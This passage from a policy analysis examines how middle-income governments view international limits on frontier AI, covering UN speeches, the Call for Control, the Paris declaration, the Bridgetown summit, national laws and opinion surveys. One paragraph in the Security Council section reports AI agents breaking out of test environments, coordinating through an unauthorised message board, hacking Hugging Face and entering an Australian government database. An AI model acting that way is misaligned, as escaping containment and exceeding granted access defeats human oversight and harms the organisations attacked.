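Tran's study of "technological swing states" argues that South Korea, Singapore and India have all gained influence from rivalry by delaying a choice between the two sides, cooperating with each on selected subjects, or translating between their rules. The three cases make this plausible but cannot test it, because Tran chose countries with unusual technical strengths and included none that tried the same approach and failed. A country without those strengths, such as Pakistan or Peru, would be a harder test. Tran also does not claim that the three countries' position in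 the network caused their influence.

The UAE had Chinese partners to give up, which probably made its alignment more valuable to Washington. Its later reward, however, may have been for loyalty. A 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described relaxed chip curbs for the UAE after its support in the Iran conflict. Leicht adds that choosing between the two powers becomes riskier if Washington restricts access to better models while Beijing sells cheaper ones freely. A country that chose the Chinese models could later find that it needed the American ones for its security.

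States that benefit when Washington and Beijing compete for them have mixed feelings about a treaty, because an agreement between the two powers would weaken that competition. But a treaty would make trusted auditors, one of the assets in Tran's study, more useful. If neither power's inspections of the other's AI would be believed, a third country with such auditors could certify what each side had done. Singapore already has testing and certification schemes, and India has ties to both Western governments and the developing world. Washington and Beijing have not yet given any third country that job for frontier AI. A state that wanted it would have to train inspectors and earn the trust of both powers before negotiations began, and moving too close to either could disqualify it.

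## What governments have said and signed, and what their publics think

No government is known to have demanded limits on AI in return for its chips, data centres or minerals, but most have now taken some public position on AI. The largest collection of statements comes from the UN General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, in which nearly every member state gave a speech. Of the 194 speeches, 128 mentioned AI, compared with only five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave a higher count of 135 leaders, quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill was counting the whole week of high-level meetings, so his figure may include remarks made outside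 the debate.

A mention can be a single sentence, so these counts mainly show that leaders now feel they have to mention AI. Their requests are more useful evidence.

### Seven middle-income governments at the UN

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments outside the West and China. Seven govern middle-income states: Argentina, Bangladesh, India, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and Türkiye. These seven disagree enough to rule out a common middle-income position, although they were hand-picked and are not a representative sample.

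Pakistan spoke most directly about limits. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. In terms of the condition for accepting a limit, he worried that S, the access an agreement adds, could be negative. MIRI's draft would give Pakistan good reason to worry, since outsiders could buy no new chips and members would need American and Chinese approval for mid-sized training runs. A cap on only the very largest runs, with no control on chip sales, would be much easier for Dar to defend at home.

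Nigeria objected to putting risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's speech. He granted that people could use AI to wage war but stressed what it could do for health, schools and farming. A government with this view expects to gain little from lower risk and a lot from later models, so a treaty would have to offer it substantial benefits. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further and promised not to regulate in advance, to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents, and to give tax incentives. Argentina might even gain from a treaty it didn't join, if developers moved there to escape the rules.

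India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. Whether this conflicts with a treaty limit depends on how high the limit is. India could accept a cap of 10^26 operations, which no current Indian model reaches, and reject MIRI's cap of 10^24 without contradicting the speech. It is harder to predict how India would treat a high cap that its own companies might reach in a few years.

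Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a binding text and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, a small high-income state, made the usual argument for negotiating in the UN, which is that every state should have a chance to shape the rules because AI will affect them all. UN negotiations would give states such as Kenya and Peru a seat from the beginning, which MIRI's plan would not. But they would probably be slow, since the UN forum on autonomous weapons took 13 years to agree to begin drafting.

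South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a low-income state, both connected AI to their minerals. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, and supported a proposed UN fund for AI skills and capacity. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules and to process more of its minerals at home. Jahangir and Hendrix don't quote either of them threatening to withhold anything. Withholding cobalt would be a weak threat anyway, because chips need so little of it. The speeches make more sense as claims to a fair share of an industry that uses African materials. Such claims give the two countries little leverage, but they could still win some support in a negotiation.

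Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. South Korea, which is rich and makes much of the world's AI memory, proposed a "Global AI Hub" so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits. Pakistan's conditional support for pacing came closest to offering a bargain. The quoted speakers expressed their governments' fears, but none offered to accept a limit in exchange for a stated number of chips, a sum of money or a guarantee of supply.

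### The Call for Control

On September 21, the day before the debate opened, Norway and Finland published a statement with the leaders or foreign ministers of 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified outside evaluators.
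- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation".
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

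The last demand is the closest to a limit, but crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting, where governments might agree to a pause or to nothing. The signatories did not ask for a cap on compute, a registry of chips or a penalty for anyone who refuses to test.

They did say that governments should reduce the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That sentence probably made the text easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign, but the only help it leads to is with evaluating AI. A Kenyan agency that could test a model in Swahili would know better whether to let hospitals use it, and could better judge how much danger a treaty removes. It would not get more chips or cheaper models.

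For the year to June 2026, the World Bank classed fifteen of the twenty countries as high-income and five as middle-income: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. The table shows how much of the world they account for, using rounded 2025 estimates from the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations, with output measured at market exchange rates.

| Group | Share of world output | Share of world population |
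|---|---|---|
| 15 high-income signatories | 13% | 3% |
| 5 middle-income signatories | 2% | 3% |
| All 20 | 15% | 6% |
| The 20 and the rest of the European Union | 25% | 9% |
| The 20 and India | 19% | 24% |

The five middle-income states have nearly half of the group's people but only about a seventh of its output. If the Call had been a treaty with the middle-power plan's threshold of 20 percent of output and 20 percent of population, it would not have taken effect, even if the Commission president's signature had bound the whole EU. Adding India alone would have met the population threshold, but output would still have been slightly too low without more of Europe.

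The number of countries that had joined rose from 21 on September 22 to 26 by September 25, according to Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). By November 20, 32 countries and the Commission had joined. For the whole group to reach 20 percent of world population, the twelve newcomers would need about 1.15 billion people between them. Without India or China, that is roughly the combined populations of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh.

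Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed on September 22. Neither South Korea nor Taiwan was among the first signatories, so the Netherlands was the only signatory with a major chokepoint in the chip supply chain. The Call therefore began without the two governments that could order a frontier developer to test its models, and without most of the governments that could put pressure on those two through hardware.

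Earlier texts attracted a different mix of countries.

| Text | Countries that signed | Frontier state among them | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement, May 2024 | 27, plus the EU | United States | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | 58 | China | Open, inclusive and ethical AI |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 at launch, 32 by November | Neither at launch | Testing, standards, a possible institution |
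| Paris declaration, November 2026 | 9 at launch, 18 two weeks later | Neither at launch | Evaluation, responsibility, incident reporting |

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the states that agreed in Seoul that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped people make chemical or biological weapons. Eight of them are middle-income states, including India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria. Nigeria therefore accepted in 2024 that the danger might be real, so Shettima's remark about paranoia in 2026 may have been an objection more to the proposed response than to the claim that the danger exists.

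The February 2025 text drew the most signatures. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that its signatories wanted wider access to the technology and less market concentration. China and India signed, while the United States and Britain did not. This pattern fits the idea that governments sign more readily for access than for control. But the 58 countries signed at a large summit that India co-hosted, which makes refusing awkward, and relations between the powers have changed since. Four texts are too few to tell which of these factors explains the difference in signatures.

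### The two frontier states

On September 23 the Security Council held its first meeting about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise, which would make it a matter for the Council.

Shortly before the meeting, the UN's scientific panel on AI had described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia has no frontier developer, so better domestic rules would have done little to prevent the intrusion. Such a state benefits from the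 testing of a model in California even if it never buys the model.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation, and had already founded its own AI cooperation organisation in July. But China did not join the Call's first signatories, whose demand for testing and verification would have applied to Chinese developers. A frontier state can support global governance in general without giving anything up while the other frontier state blocks it.

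The Center also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Unlike any of the four texts in the table, it has both frontier states as parties. It does not restrict what either side builds, but it could reduce the chance that one mistakes the other's accident for an attack, and reporting accidents to each other may make it easier for the two governments to discuss limits later. It would do less for other states, because if the two governments share reports only with each other, Australia or Kenya would still depend on a company's honesty to learn that an agent had entered their systems. Non-frontier states therefore have good reason to keep asking for shared reporting, as the Call's signatories did.

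The Council also heard from AI companies and scientists. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common testing standards and a system for reporting incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed verification so that states could check each other's commitments. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an incident. Xinhua does not report that any of them asked for a cap on training.

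Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought the biggest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest, and he wanted wider use of open-source tools. His argument is probably the one that appeals most to governments like Pakistan's. Open models help a ministry defend itself when no company will sell it a better model, but they also help attackers. A treaty that banned the most capable open models would have to give defenders an alternative.

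Six days later President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). If the companies keep to them, other countries will get some of the safety without giving anything in return. But those countries would have no say in the standards and no way to object if a company dropped them.

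### Paris and Bridgetown

The leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed a further text in Paris on November 9. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Eight are rich and Sierra Leone is low-income, so no middle-income state signed that day. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not signed the Call in September. These three, Sierra Leone and the original twenty are the states that have signed at least one of the two texts, and they account for about 25 percent of world output and 9 percent of world population.

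The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. Policymakers and developers together promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive test results.

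The repository might be the most valuable part for a country with no testing laboratory. A regulator in Nairobi could look up how a model behaved in someone else's tests and spend its own budget on questions that matter locally. But governments that did not sign could use the repository too, so it gives no government a reason to sign.

In the Paris text, the developers also acknowledged the risk that users remove the safeguards from open-weight models, but said that any response should preserve the benefits of open development for research, innovation and safety. A middle-income government that relies on an open model as its alternative to an American supplier should welcome that wording, and might want something similar in any treaty.

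Most of the remaining promises depend on rules that others have to write. The signatories committed to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which requires little where no authority has set any. They also said they would explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. That seems fair, since the text sets no deadline and no penalty. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, later suggested a penalty when he argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. Developers that refused would lose sales, and the threat would work far better for the EU than for Kenya acting alone.

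Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. He wanted the framework ready within a year. Gill had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

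Many countries would start with little capacity or experience. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. At the UN's first dialogue on governing AI, in July, 111 of the countries present were joining a discussion of the subject for the first time, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A government that new to the subject is unlikely to have worked out what it would lose under a training cap, and might accept or refuse one for reasons largely unrelated to its interests.

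Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country has a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). A pool of a thousand H100s would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, not counting the building or the electricity. At OpenAI's ratio of one chip per thousand users, it could serve about a million people, several times the population of Barbados. A small island could not justify buying that many chips for itself, and shared chips would also be in use more of the time.

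A regional pool would fit fairly well into a treaty. A thousand chips could reach MIRI's cap on training in about a month, so the parties would want to monitor them, and inspectors could do that more easily at one site than at twenty. Members would have to settle who gets the chips when demand is high, and the host could cut off its neighbours just as a foreign supplier could. Members would also still need American permission to buy the best chips. But nobody in Bridgetown proposed the pools as compensation for accepting a limit, and the participants who wanted frontier AI kept under human control treated that as a separate request.

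Mottley made a more unusual demand. She agreed that a frontier company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". The United States used such a power over supply in June, and Mottley was asking for an equivalent for the customer. A kill switch would protect Barbados if a product it had bought started to behave dangerously. It would not stop an agent that attacked from a server abroad, as in Australia's case, so liability might matter more. But a small country would have trouble collecting damages from a foreign company without help from the company's own courts or a treaty.

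### What a signature costs

These texts would be stronger evidence if signing them required governments to give something up. Suppose, as an illustration, that 30 percent of governments would make a sacrifice for a limit on AI. If 90 percent of them sign a declaration that requires no sacrifice, and half of the other governments sign because it looks good, only 44 percent of signatories would be willing to make one. If signing required enough sacrifice that only one in ten of the unwilling governments signed, while the willing signed at the same rate, the share would be 79 percent.

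In the same example, only 8 percent of the governments that refuse to sign a declaration that requires nothing of them would give something up for a limit, so a refusal would be better evidence of a government's position than a signature. Real refusals are harder to interpret, because a government may decline to join a text for other reasons, such as who wrote it. India did not join the Call but did sign the Seoul statement.

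Kazakhstan has joined both the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led cooperation organisation, and its president also signed the Call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call in September and the San Francisco Declaration in November. These commitments are compatible mainly because none of them requires much of the states that made them.

Some governments have followed up. On November 12 Norway and Britain agreed to explore joint work on testing, computing infrastructure and international oversight, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). Their agreement is also non-binding, and they hope to replace it with a more specific memorandum. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while his country chairs the G20 in 2027. No signatory of the Call is known to have given up, or offered to give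 up, chips, sales or access to a model for the sake of a limit. A government would show what it wants much more clearly if it paid for other countries' chips in return for their signatures, or refused to buy an untested model.

### What governments have put into law

Domestic law is stronger evidence of a government's commitment than a declaration, because the government has to enforce a law and companies may object to it. The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues looked for four kinds of provisions on general-purpose AI in its twenty jurisdictions: assessment of severe risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had at least three kinds, and eleven had all four. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in guidance, strategies, codes and bills.

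The first thing the Call's signatories demand of companies is that they evaluate their models, but none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to do so. Almost all the bodies that other governments had set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on what they found. Prohibitions covered the uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities, so an authority would usually have to wait for some harm before it could step in.

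These governments may not want such duties enough to accept the drawbacks, or they may see no point in them. A Brazilian regulator can fine a bank in São Paulo but has much less power over a laboratory in San Francisco. Leicht, whose sceptical argument the study examines, thinks such states can do more by governing how their own organisations use AI. The study also notes that many of the governments care more about getting a fair share of the benefits than about the rules it counted. A lack of binding duties is therefore weaker evidence of indifference in Brazil than it would be in the United States.

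A developer may also be able to satisfy a foreign law without changing its model. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that data-protection rules spread from Europe because firms had to rebuild their systems and then had no reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for strict markets. On this view, a Kenyan law requiring a risk report would get Kenya the report but no change to the model. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and tailoring a model to each market costs so much that companies would follow the code worldwide. If so, Kenya would benefit from Europe's rules without passing its own.

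Governments' laws sometimes suggest different positions from their speeches. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil is legislating ahead of several G7 members. Nigeria's drafts are hard to reconcile with the view that it rejects regulation. It may be willing to regulate foreign companies in its own market while opposing international limits on what Nigerians can have, which would be consistent. If so, it would be easier to persuade Nigeria to accept mandatory testing than a pause.

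Few middle-income states have negotiated binding AI rules with other countries. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy is open to countries outside Europe, and eleven non-members helped write it. Five were Latin American and the other six were rich. None came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final.

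### What publics think

Surveys usually find that people in middle-income countries are more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Agreement was highest in China, at 83 percent. It was 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands.

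Ipsos mostly interviews people online, and it cautions that its samples in countries such as Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Its surveys therefore overrepresent the people most likely to gain from AI in the countries where the results are most positive. A farmer without a smartphone might be less enthusiastic, or might have no opinion.

A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues report that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, against 39 percent in advanced ones. The survey uses the International Monetary Fund's classification of emerging economies, which includes China and rich Gulf states, so the average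 for middle-income states without frontier AI could differ.

The Pew Research Center found less of a divide in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, nine of them middle-income. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned, more excited, or equally both. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned and 16 percent more excited. Income clearly doesn't explain all of the variation, since about half of Brazilians were more concerned, roughly the same share as in the United States and Italy, while in rich South Korea only 16 percent were.

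The surveys probably disagree partly because their questions were worded differently. A person can think that AI products do more good than harm and still be more concerned than excited about where they are leading. Only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of people in France, Germany, Japan and the United States. Opinions based on so little information could change quickly after a serious accident or a very useful new service, and all three surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

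Optimism about AI does not seem to turn people against regulation. In the KPMG and Melbourne survey, 70 percent thought AI needed regulation and about three-quarters wanted international laws. The 2023 edition covered 17 countries and found a majority for regulation in all of them except India, so support may be somewhat weaker there. Brazil and South Africa were among the countries with majorities, so support is not limited to rich countries.

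Respondents were not asked what they would give up for regulation. A Brazilian who favours regulation might not favour waiting five more years for a cheaper way to diagnose cancer. "Regulation" can also mean privacy rules or labels on fake videos, which most people would support whatever they thought about frontier models. The results are reasonable evidence that a middle-income government could sign a testing agreement without angering voters, but they provide very little evidence about how voters would react to a long pause.

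Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55 percent trusted their own country, 53 percent the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. An agreement run by the United States and China alone would put the two least trusted of these in charge. A middle-income government might find an agreement easier to defend at home if other countries had a real vote. Trust in the national government to regulate AI was highest in India, at 89 percent, followed by Indonesia at 74 percent. Leaders in both countries could probably accept or refuse a limit without much public resistance, at least until people felt its effects.
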